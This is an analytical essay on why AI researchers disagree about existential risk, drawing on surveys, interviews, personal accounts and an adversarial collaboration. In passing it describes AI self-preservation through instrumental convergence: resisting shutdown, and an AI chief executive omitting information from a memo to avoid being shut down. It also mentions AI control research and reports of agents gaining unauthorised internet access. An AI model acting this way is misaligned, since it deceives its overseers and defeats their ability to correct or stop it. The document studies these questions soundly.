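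Knowing how models work does not by itself lead people to think they could be dangerous. A master's student in machine learning raised the subject with other graduate students, who were sceptical. They said AI was just a lot of matrix multiplication, the arithmetic neural networks run on, and asked how something without agency or consciousness could take over the world.

The usual answer in the safety literature is instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, because they help with almost anything. Suppose a company tells an AI system that is good at planning to maximise profit. The system cannot raise profits once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. If the argument is right, an AI could resist its operators without being conscious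 or malicious. It would only need goals and the ability to plan for them. Much of the disagreement is about whether future systems will have goals in this sense.

### Who knows the safety arguments

Severin Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* measured how well AI researchers know these ideas and whether those who know them are more worried. Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students and the fellows of ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. About 10% (111 people) replied. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship.

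Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the idea, which contradicts the paper's results because that figure excludes people who had heard of it but knew little about it. More respondents (47%) knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

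Researchers can also hold an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. There were similar gaps for the machine-learning terms. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data, though most of them presumably follow it whenever they train a model.

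Respondents who knew the safety ideas better were more worried, but only slightly. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). With so few respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to almost zero. Some comparisons look more striking. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of everyone else.

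A handful of safety researchers may account for much of this correlation. Their published averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that if all seven knew instrumental convergence well, they could produce a correlation of around −0.2 even if knowing the idea made no difference to anyone else. Recalculating without them would show whether any correlation remains.

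Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the safety research rather than from rejecting its premises. That is possible, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read it.

The safety researchers also seemed to expect AGI sooner. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. Academics were close to neutral on whether AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" (3.18 out of 5), while safety researchers mostly disagreed (1.86). Safety researchers were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce it (3.57, against 2.40 for academics). The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so the two literatures seem to have somewhat different readers.

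### An experiment with four passages

The same survey contained a small experiment on whether reading changes minds. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a short passage, and then rated the statements again. Survey software gave each of them one of four passages at random:

- an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell summarises the fear that people will give AI the wrong objectives
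- part of Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of the near future
- a news article from *WIRED* about blocking the malicious use of AI, which does not mention AGI and served as the comparison

Readers became very slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Readers rated Russell's passage the most convincing. Two of the published objections came from people who disliked an author extending the trend on a graph and treating the result as a forecast.

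Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. If people's second answers closely followed their first (for example, with a correlation of 0.8), the margin of error for comparing one passage with the *WIRED* article is about 0.45 points. Combining the three warnings reduces it to just under 0.4.

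The experiment is good evidence against a large effect. Academics and safety researchers were 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated, and a passage that moved academics halfway across that gap would almost certainly have shown up. An average shift of 0.2 points, equivalent to one reader in five moving by one point, could easily have gone unnoticed, though it would be quite large for a text that takes less than five minutes to read. The experiment also doesn't show how views change after reading a whole book or thinking about an argument for several months.

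Field interprets the lack of change as evidence that researchers hold coherent worldviews that resist new arguments. The data are equally consistent with a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

### An hour of conversation

In a conversation, people can raise objections and hear the replies. In February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field. Almost all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, the interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and participants were paid. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so interest in that topic should not have drawn people in. But Gates says that the response rate was very low and biased the sample towards friendly people.

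The interviews covered two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was instrumental convergence, called "instrumental incentives" in the interviews. Gates asked researchers to imagine an AI chief executive that needs a human's approval and leaves awkward information out of a memo so that nobody shuts it down.

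At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called the first argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 must have said both. A common objection was that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work. The number who accepted the second argument was also 55. Those who objected to it mostly replied that designers would not set up a system's objective in this way, or that people or other AI systems would be watching the system.

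About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Those who had heard of alignment were more likely to accept the argument about instrumental incentives, but only slightly more likely to accept the other argument. This is consistent with the weak relationship in Field's survey.

Some researchers changed their positions during the interview. Of the 30 who said at some point that AI able to replace all human jobs would never exist, nine also estimated when it would arrive. The analysts checked four of these cases, and in all four the estimate came after the denial. These changes may reflect how tentative the first answers were more than how strong the arguments were, since many of the researchers had probably never had to put a date on AGI before.

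Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Just over half (42) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new in their work. These are large numbers for a single conversation with a stranger, and much more impressive than the result of Field's experiment.

But nobody asked the researchers what the lasting effect was. Those who had not accepted the first argument were more likely to report one than those who had, so some may simply have found the conversation interesting, or thought of better objections afterwards. The person asking had also interviewed and paid them, so some may have said yes to be polite. None of the 13 researchers who had expressed interest in working on alignment later reported doing anything new, while 12 who had either said no to such work or not discussed it did. There was no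 comparison group, so nobody knows how many researchers would have changed their views anyway over the same months.

A conversation can also leave a sceptic's views largely unchanged. *AI Safety*, a 2024 blog post, describes a discussion with two safety researchers, Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre. The blogger, a researcher who had heard little about existential risk before, agreed with most of what they said about current AI but remained sceptical. The blogger thought the arguments depended on philosophical premises, such as the possibility of silicon minds, and on forecasts, which people are bad at making. The blogger had not thought about the philosophy, and so gave a lot of weight to what experts agree on. People in this position may wait for their colleagues to be persuaded before changing their own minds.

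### What researchers like to read

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a pilot study later in 2022, Gates and a colleague asked about 28 machine-learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. The researchers gave the highest ratings to *More Is Different for AI* by Jacob Steinhardt, who is also a machine-learning researcher. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI, a favourite among effective altruists, came last. The researchers said they wanted to hear from people in their own field and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

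The study measured whether researchers liked a text, not whether it changed their minds. One commenter pointed out that the popular pieces tended to say less about extinction. Researchers may have preferred them because they could agree with them while believing less. The researchers could also see who wrote each piece, and a talk by Gates, one of the study's organisers, came second.

The preferences help explain why the two literatures remain separate. Machine-learning researchers learn to trust claims that have been tested by experiment, and nobody can run the experiment on a superintelligent system. Many of the safety arguments they disliked were therefore of a kind they had been trained to distrust, whether or not the arguments were right.

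### Four accounts of learning about AI

A few people have described in detail how their views developed as they learned about AI. David Krueger, who co-wrote the interview study on automated AI research, has described how he came to the field as a student in 2012. Lawrence Chan began a doctorate in autumn 2018 and looked back on it in *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*. Chan took the format from Erik Jenner's *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, written partway through a doctorate in AI safety. Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a Finnish data scientist with a master's degree in machine learning, wrote in 2022 about trying and failing to form an opinion on AI risk.

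| Writer | Period | Timeline | View of the risk | Main causes the writer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger | From 2012 | From at least a century to a couple of decades | Worried before starting, and stayed worried | An online course on neural networks |
| Lawrence Chan | 2018 to 2024 | Median from 2050–60 to 2035 | Substantially lower | Success of larger models; more people working on safety |
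| Jenner | 2022 to 2024 | Slightly shorter | Less fear of scheming AI, more of careless companies | Research experience, then reading, then conversations |
| Hyvärinen | 2018 to 2022 | None given | No settled view | Reading, which answered some questions and raised others |

Timelines became shorter in all three accounts that mention them, but views of the risk changed in different directions. Learning more about AI therefore does not seem to make people generally more pessimistic.

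Krueger's views changed fastest. As an undergraduate he thought nobody in AI had any idea how to build a humanlike system. Then he watched Geoffrey Hinton's lectures and learned that neural networks, which he had heard did not work, had won a major image-recognition contest. He was even more impressed that they could generate text that was largely incoherent but contained plausible-looking new words. Within an afternoon he decided he needed to join a research group in the field. Before he arrived at the University of Montreal in 2013, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might look forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not really have considered the question. He found that most of them had not really considered it.

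Krueger's colleagues did not talk him out of his worry about AI. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, Yoshua Bengio, then one of Krueger's supervisors and still a sceptic, sent the group an article criticising an open letter on AI risk. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, starting a 66-message email discussion. By his account, nearly everyone he talked to about it at first mocked him or called him a fear-monger. That he stayed worried suggests that training does not simply pass on a group's beliefs, though he is an unusual test because he had joined the field largely because of the danger.

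Lawrence Chan initially shared the views of MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, and expected AGI to need several major insights and then arrive suddenly. Chan had heard the argument, including from people at OpenAI, that simply making models larger would keep improving them, but did not believe it until GPT-2 came out in 2019. Chan gave several reasons for a lower risk estimate: the number of full-time safety researchers had grown from about 20 to somewhere between 300 and 1,000, governments might slow AGI down, and simple safety techniques had worked better than expected.

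Reading a great deal of the academic literature changed Chan's views modestly. Chan became more confident that it would contain some relevant insights and less hopeful of finding "the missing component of all of AGI safety" in a paper from 1983. Chan had also expected theoretical work on machine learning to help with alignment but came to think it had been nearly useless.

Jenner reports smaller changes, and thinks his views probably moved more in the year and a half before the doctorate than during it. One change came from reading work by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, on how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. This convinced him that early AGI would find it hard to scheme against careful developers. Safety literature can therefore make someone less worried, at least about a particular danger. Jenner also says that reading finished papers had given him a distorted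 idea of research, which turned out to be much messier and more random.

Both doctoral accounts drew replies about social influence. One reader told Jenner that almost all his changes in view were what one would expect from someone trying to fit in with a pleasant group of people working on AI risk. Jenner agreed that his views had moved towards those of certain people, but found it hard to say how much was due to their arguments and how much to exposure or a wish to belong. He added that he had copied some of his *earlier* beliefs, such as that AI would bring either utopia or everyone's death, from his "ingroup" without much thought. Another reader told Chan that the changes could almost serve as a summary of how views had shifted for the average person in the San Francisco Bay Area who worries about AI. Chan replied that this seemed right, at least in direction.

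Hyvärinen had five years' experience in the field and helped run a Finnish effective altruism group in which many people were worried about AI. Her professors had taught her that the real dangers were bias, surveillance and lost jobs. In 2021 she read *Superintelligence* and took the risk less seriously afterwards, partly because one of its proposals involved the values of AIs built by aliens elsewhere in a multiverse. She liked Russell's *Human Compatible* much better, and then took an online course on AGI safety. By the end she could explain why the easy solutions to the alignment problem fail, but she still could not say whether the problem was urgent.

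She asked course participants who already had a machine-learning background what had convinced them. Three replied, and all three named *Superintelligence*, a book that had put her off. When she asked her friends what they had read before they were convinced, the most common answer was that they had started reading because they had always found the subject important.

Hyvärinen also noticed that she found other threats to humanity, such as a disease escaping from a laboratory, more plausible than AI, and that she knew nothing about biology. She wondered whether people believe only in the dangers they don't understand, though she later rejected this idea. Working with real models had made her aware of everything AI needs to function, such as suitable training data, and she could not tell which of these limits people making safety arguments were assuming away.

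She had learned to speak in discussions in what she called an "AI safety compatible" mode, using the right terms and seeming confident. After each course meeting, she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. A survey of the course would have recorded her as more convinced than she was. She also admitted that being persuaded would have been convenient, because she could then have done valuable work with people she admired.

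### How language researchers met GPT-3

Natural language processing changed faster than almost any other field of science. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in the field about the years from 2017 to 2023. In that time, Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and OpenAI released GPT-3 and then ChatGPT.

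"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, but its importance was not clear to all of its early readers. Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford, missed it and still finds it very understated. Ray Mooney discussed it in his reading group at the University of Texas. He thought it was interesting but the wrong model of how language works, while his doctoral student Nazneen Rajani, who was in the group, recalls thinking that it looked like a turning point. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembers his team dismissing transformers that summer as a flash in the pan.

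Mooney explains that he had not realised what a "very conceptually wrong model" could do with enough data. His extensive knowledge of language gave him a reason to doubt the design. Others in the field had theoretical doubts too. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language could never learn its meaning. They compared such a system to an octopus that intercepts people's messages and learns to imitate them without ever having seen life on land.

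The same expertise also let researchers see at once how good GPT-3 was, because they knew, as a casual user would not, which problems had been hard. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access in 2020 and tried the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and calls the experience a "career-existential crisis". Potts gave the model logic questions to prove to his group that it had only memorised its answers. After several attempts, he had to tell them that it was "much more than a party trick".

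Sam Bowman, then at New York University, had seen the trend earlier while checking the results that researchers submitted to a public ranking of language models. More and more of the improvement came from using old or simple ideas on a larger scale. Bowman began to ask what would happen if this went on for a few more years, while most people in the field assumed that progress would soon need new breakthroughs. He now works at Anthropic. Seeing the evidence did not always lead researchers to ask what it meant for the future. Julian Michael, a doctoral student at the time, also saw that scaling worked but did not find it interesting.

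Doctoral students had to decide which senior researchers to believe. Julie Kallini, an undergraduate at Princeton during these disputes, did not know which side to join because her adviser and professors she admired elsewhere were on different sides. Liam Dugan, one of Callison-Burch's colleagues at Pennsylvania, says that students who wanted their research to last practically had to take a side, because it determined how they looked at problems. Many in the field also disapproved of papers about GPT-3 because it was a private company's product. A student who avoided GPT-3 for that reason would have spent less time with the most capable model available.

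GPT-3 had amazed Dugan, and he liked to show it to people on his laptop. Yet when he read the questions in the 2022 survey of language researchers at his first conference, he thought some of the positions sounded like those of "nutcases". He dismissed people who expected scaling to lead to general intelligence. ChatGPT came out a few months later. At a large conference the following week, people asked whether it would be the field's last.

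The abilities of language models surprised the researchers, but this does not mean that the believers in AGI were right about dates or dangers. The researchers could reasonably disagree about what would follow. Bender, for example, still considered chatbots a dead end after these events.

### Why such accounts are weak evidence

The people who volunteer these stories are unlikely to be typical. Doctoral students whose opinion of AGI never changed, or who never formed one, have little reason to write an essay about it. Jenner and Lawrence Chan wrote for a forum whose readers already care about AI risk. Quanta's journalists chose whom to interview for a story about upheaval, so they would have had less use for researchers who felt none.

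Researchers may also misremember their earlier views. In 2024, Chan estimated what the answer "would've probably" been in 2018, rather than looking up an old forecast. Mooney and Potts described their first reactions after the importance of transformers was widely known. Krueger could quote his old emails about the argument with Bengio, so his account of it is more reliable than his recollection of an afternoon in 2012. People also leave things out. Chan removed a passage about AI companies from the public version, explaining that it might annoy METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

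Even a perfectly accurate account would leave the cause of Chan's change in views uncertain, because AI was improving during the same period. Chan's median moved 15 to 25 years earlier over five and a half years of research. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Many respondents had finished their doctorates long before, so most of Chan's change could have come from seeing the same new models as everyone else.

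## Does exposure change minds or attract people who already agree?

Selection alone could produce a gap between AI researchers and outsiders. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 computer science graduates, 300 are worried and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, while the other 700 put it at 2%. The worried graduates are keener to work in AI, so one in three of them joins the field, compared with one in seven of the others. The field gains 100 people from each group, and their average estimate is 16%. The 200 worried and 600 unworried graduates who don't join have an average estimate of 9%.

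A survey with replies from 15% of each group would show this gap, but it would show the same gap if training had caused it. Suppose instead that only 250 of the 1,000 graduates were worried at first, and that worry didn't affect who joined. Fifty worried and 150 unworried graduates enter the field, and their training persuades 50 of the unworried ones that the risk is 30%. The field again has 100 worried and 100 unworried people.

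Or suppose that training persuades nobody, so the field still has 50 worried members and 150 unworried ones. If 30% of the worried members and 10% of the unworried ones answer the survey, each group sends 15 replies. The replies average 16%, although the average for the whole field is 9%.

| Cause of the gap | Worried at the start | Joined the field | Persuaded by training | Replies from the field | Average reply from the field and from outside |
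|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 300 of 1,000 | 100 worried, 100 unworried | 0 | 15 worried, 15 unworried | 16% and 9% |
| Training | 250 of 1,000 | 50 worried, 150 unworried | 50 | 15 worried, 15 unworried | 16% and 9% |
| Unequal response | 250 of 1,000 | 50 worried, 150 unworried | 0 | 15 worried, 15 unworried | 16% and 9% |

A bigger survey would not distinguish the three accounts, because they predict the same answers at any sample size. The causes can also work in opposite directions. If training lowered people's estimates while selection raised them, the survey would show only the net effect.

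Some groups of researchers do answer surveys less often than others. When Grace and colleagues looked up the people they had invited to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they found that industry researchers were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who did not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate. Differences in opinion can't be checked this way, because there is no way to look up the views of people who never replied.

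### Years in the field and time spent thinking

If working in AI steadily made people more or less worried, long-serving researchers should differ from newcomers. In the 2023 survey they differed only a little, and if anything the longest-serving worried less. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. The share was 54.4% among those with five or more years in their current field, 51.4% among those with ten or more, and 48.0% among those with twenty or more. These groups overlap, so the real difference between the newest and most experienced researchers is somewhat larger than it looks. Among groups sorted by citations, the share ranged from 56% to 62%.

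Seniority made no significant difference to timeline estimates either, though each group compared had only 36 to 65 people. Workplace also made little difference to risk estimates, with industry and university researchers both giving a median of 5%.

Training could still affect beliefs. Someone who began a doctorate in 2003 entered the field when AGI was a fringe subject, while someone who began in 2021 had already seen GPT-3. If recent entrants arrive more worried, and years of research also make people more worried, the two effects could cancel out. Training might also change beliefs only in the first year or two, or the people it changed most might have left the field.

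Respondents' answers varied more with where they took their first degree than with seniority. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. They also gave a median probability of 10% to AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% among graduates of European and North American universities. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and co-authors, found in 2019 that researchers with Asian first degrees gave timelines about half as long as those with North American ones, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for the form of the question. Some of the disagreement among researchers may therefore predate their research training, though it could also reflect where they work now or what they work on.

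On at least one question, people who had thought more about the subject gave higher risk estimates. Respondents who had given it "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had given it little or very little thought.

A much larger difference reported in the same appendix cannot be right as printed. According to one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the next table gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The percentages also conflict with the survey's main result. They imply that about 1,000 people in these two groups gave more than 10%, but only about 1,030 people in the whole survey gave 10% or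 more, so almost none of the nearly 1,000 respondents in neither group could have done so. The modest difference between 5% and 9% is safer to use.

Grace and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret the link between thought and worry. Thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, in which case the more worried group deserves more trust. But people also think more about things that already worry them. Something else could cause both, such as having friends who often talk about AI risk. Respondents also reported their past thinking from memory, and worried people may remember more of it.

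### Asking the same people again

Surveying the same people twice can at least show whether they changed their minds. In 2019 Zhang and co-authors wrote to all 352 researchers who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2016 these 49, as a group, had given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062, which was 46 years away. In 2019 they moved that date to 2076, which was 57 years away.

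The change was not statistically significant, and in so small a group, a few people who changed their answers a lot could have caused it. Using one method for both years, Zhang and co-authors found little difference between the date for everyone who answered in 2016 (2058) and the date for the new researchers they surveyed in 2019 (2060). The new researchers were asked about a slightly easier milestone, machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker, so their date is not directly comparable with the answers of the 49.

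Three more years of research did not lead this group to expect AGI much sooner. But all 49 had already published at a leading conference by 2016, so any effect of doctoral training on their views had probably mostly occurred before the first survey. The study also did not follow anyone outside the field, whose forecasts might have changed by just as much in response to disappointing or exciting progress in AI over those three years.

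The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer, three-year survey that includes superforecasters and the public as well as AI experts. In spring 2026 the institute repeated questions from about nine months earlier and found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact. Superforecasters usually have no special training in AI, but both groups had lived through the same nine months of news, so it is hard to attribute the experts' change to their work alone. The survey cannot show how training affects beliefs, however, because its experts were already established when it began.

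### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree investigate a question together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week collaboration of this kind on AI risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants.

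Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the year before, all of them had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject well. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

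The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, which argues that this may be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Participants from the two sides debated on a private forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's position. They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe", which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

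| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
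| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The worried group's median estimate fell by a fifth and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, but the worried group's final median was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, while five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

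The debate itself caused only some of this movement. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the recent release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Some of these participants would presumably have changed their estimates just from following the news, without taking part in the debate.

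Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap very well. In a final survey, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics knew about instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to hurry, but were still not persuaded. They said that many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for disaster rested on theory with few real examples.

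The sceptics did not expect AI to stay weak, and they gave almost the same chance as the worried participants that it would beat people at nearly all cognitive work this century. But they expected some important tasks to keep needing humans, physical abilities to lag behind mental ones, and society to have time to respond. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to broader outlooks. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

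Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best they found was a report from METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics generally said that real demonstrations would move them more than arguments would. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had gained unauthorised internet access is close to what they had in mind. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be an easy way to check whether such demonstrations do change the sceptics' minds.

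Another question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of catastrophe. One worried participant, whom the report calls Riley, gave this a 20% chance. Riley's risk estimate was 30% and would fall to 15% if the researchers did so. To be consistent, it would have to rise to about 34% if they did not, since 0.2 × 15% plus 0.8 × 33.75% makes 30%. The typical sceptic's estimate would not change either way. Each group found changes of mind among its own peers very informative but had little interest in those on the other side.

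That could be conformity. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people assume peers whose reasoning they trust have seen important new evidence, but their study could not distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, it matters a good deal whose opinions a newcomer learns to trust.

The collaboration is strong evidence against the idea that sceptics would agree with the worried side if they heard its arguments properly. Its eighty hours far exceed the few minutes of reading in Field's experiment. It is weaker evidence about students, because the institute chose participants who disagreed sharply, and the sceptics had already defended their low estimates in a tournament. Someone who has never considered the question should be easier to persuade. Studying arguments about AI is also a different experience from training models for several years among people who do the same.

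Small shifts in belief are common when committed opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether scholars who had taken part in such projects thought they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as either.

### Economists, toxicologists and nuclear scientists

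Economists have argued about the same problem for decades. Economics students tend to act more selfishly than other students in experiments, either because their courses teach them to or because selfish people choose economics.

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. About 60% of economics students betrayed their partner, compared with 39% of other students. Among students of other subjects, older students cooperated more than younger ones, but economics students hardly differed by age. This suggests that economics courses may have held back a change that other students went through. But the older and younger players were different people, so selection could also have produced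 this pattern.

John Carter and Michael Irons had reported contrary evidence in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?* (1991). In a game about dividing money, economics students kept more for themselves than other students did, and the difference was already present among first-year students who had barely begun studying economics.

Later studies looked at real donations. The University of Zurich asks its students every term whether they want to give a few francs to two funds for fellow students in need. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) found that economics students gave less than other students from the start and that further study did not reduce their giving. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) used similar records from the University of Washington, which tracked each student's courses and donations over time. Students who went on to major in economics gave less than others, and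 their courses did not change this. However, students from other departments gave less after taking an economics course.

The Washington result suggests that exposure to AI research may change people who come across the field by accident more than people who chose it because they already shared its outlook. Surveys of established researchers would miss this difference. If it exists, a single course on AI safety could affect a robotics student more than a whole fellowship affects someone who has read LessWrong for years. The analogy is loose, though, because giving to charity is a matter of values, whereas a risk estimate is a belief about the world, which a course might change by supplying good evidence.

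Research on other risks shows that experts' judgements vary with their employers and disciplines. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed American toxicologists for *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992). Those in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities and government did. The toxicologists also disagreed sharply about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people, so the evidence left much to their own judgement.

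In *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their discipline, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

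Both surveys questioned people only once, so, as with the 1,000 imaginary graduates, they can't show whether exposure changed people's views or attracted people who already held them. An industrial toxicologist may have become less worried about chemicals on the job, or may have taken the job because chemicals already seemed safe enough. Similarly, a biologist may worry about radiation because of what biologists know about living tissue, or because people who worry about the environment are more likely to take up biology.

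In 2023, AI researchers in industry and universities gave the same median estimate of risk, whereas the toxicologists' views differed by employer. This may be because few industry respondents worked on the most capable models, or because company staff answered the survey less often. Frontier laboratories, unlike chemical companies, may also attract people who think the product is dangerous.

### A study that could separate the explanations

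A better study would survey people before they started training. Suppose an AI safety fellowship has many more good applicants than places. Independent researchers could ask every applicant for an AGI timeline and a risk estimate. They would promise not to show the answers to the people choosing the fellows, because applicants might otherwise write what they thought the selectors wanted to hear. The researchers would also put the same questions to similar students who did not apply.

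The researchers then compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar in ability and interest, apart from a small difference in scores. The programme could improve the comparison by drawing lots among applicants near the cut-off, so that only chance decides which of them get in. Both groups answer the questions again halfway through the fellowship, at the end, and one and two years later.

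In a hypothetical survey, students who never applied for a fellowship put the risk of catastrophe at 8% on average, while successful and unsuccessful applicants both put it at 15%. A year later, the fellows average 21% and the unsuccessful applicants 18%. The initial seven-point gap between applicants and non-applicants is selection, since it existed before the fellowship started. The unsuccessful applicants' three-point rise reflects news about AI and anything else that affected both groups of applicants. The fellowship accounts for the other three points of the fellows' six-point rise.

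Unequal response rates could still bias the result. Unsuccessful applicants have no obligation to reply, and those who have lost interest in AI would be the least likely to do so. The researchers would have to pay well for every answer, especially from people who had ignored earlier requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect, they would also need roughly 400 people in each group if individual estimates typically shift by about 15 points in either direction. Several programmes would probably have to pool their applicants over several years.

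Even a clear effect would not show whether fellows had learned something or picked up the views of the people around them. If their estimates jumped in the first fortnight and drifted back after they went home, social influence would be a more likely cause than evidence. The programme could also randomly assign fellows to suitable mentors with different views. If fellows moved towards their own mentor's view, that would show the mentor's influence, though mentors can influence people through good arguments as well as by example. Asking fellows for forecasts that can be checked within a year would show whether they had also become more accurate.

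The results would apply best to people near the cut-off, who may be easier to influence than the strongest applicants. Some of those who missed out would find another fellowship or read the same material on their own, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. This problem is worse for doctorates, because students apply to many departments at once and a good applicant rejected by one usually gets into another. At frontier laboratories, unsuccessful candidates often go to a competitor. The closest substitute there would be to survey new staff on the day they accept the job and every year afterwards, even after they leave.

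## Does building AI make someone good at forecasting it?

A third view is that building AI and predicting its future are separate skills. An engineer who works on a language model learns why one training run failed and which change fixed the next. A forecast of AGI also depends on how fast investment grows, whether governments step in and how long the remaining problems take to solve, and training models gives little practice at judging any of these. Researchers could therefore be well informed and free of pressure from colleagues and still predict AGI's arrival poorly. Grace and colleagues caution that their own respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

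### Research on expert prediction

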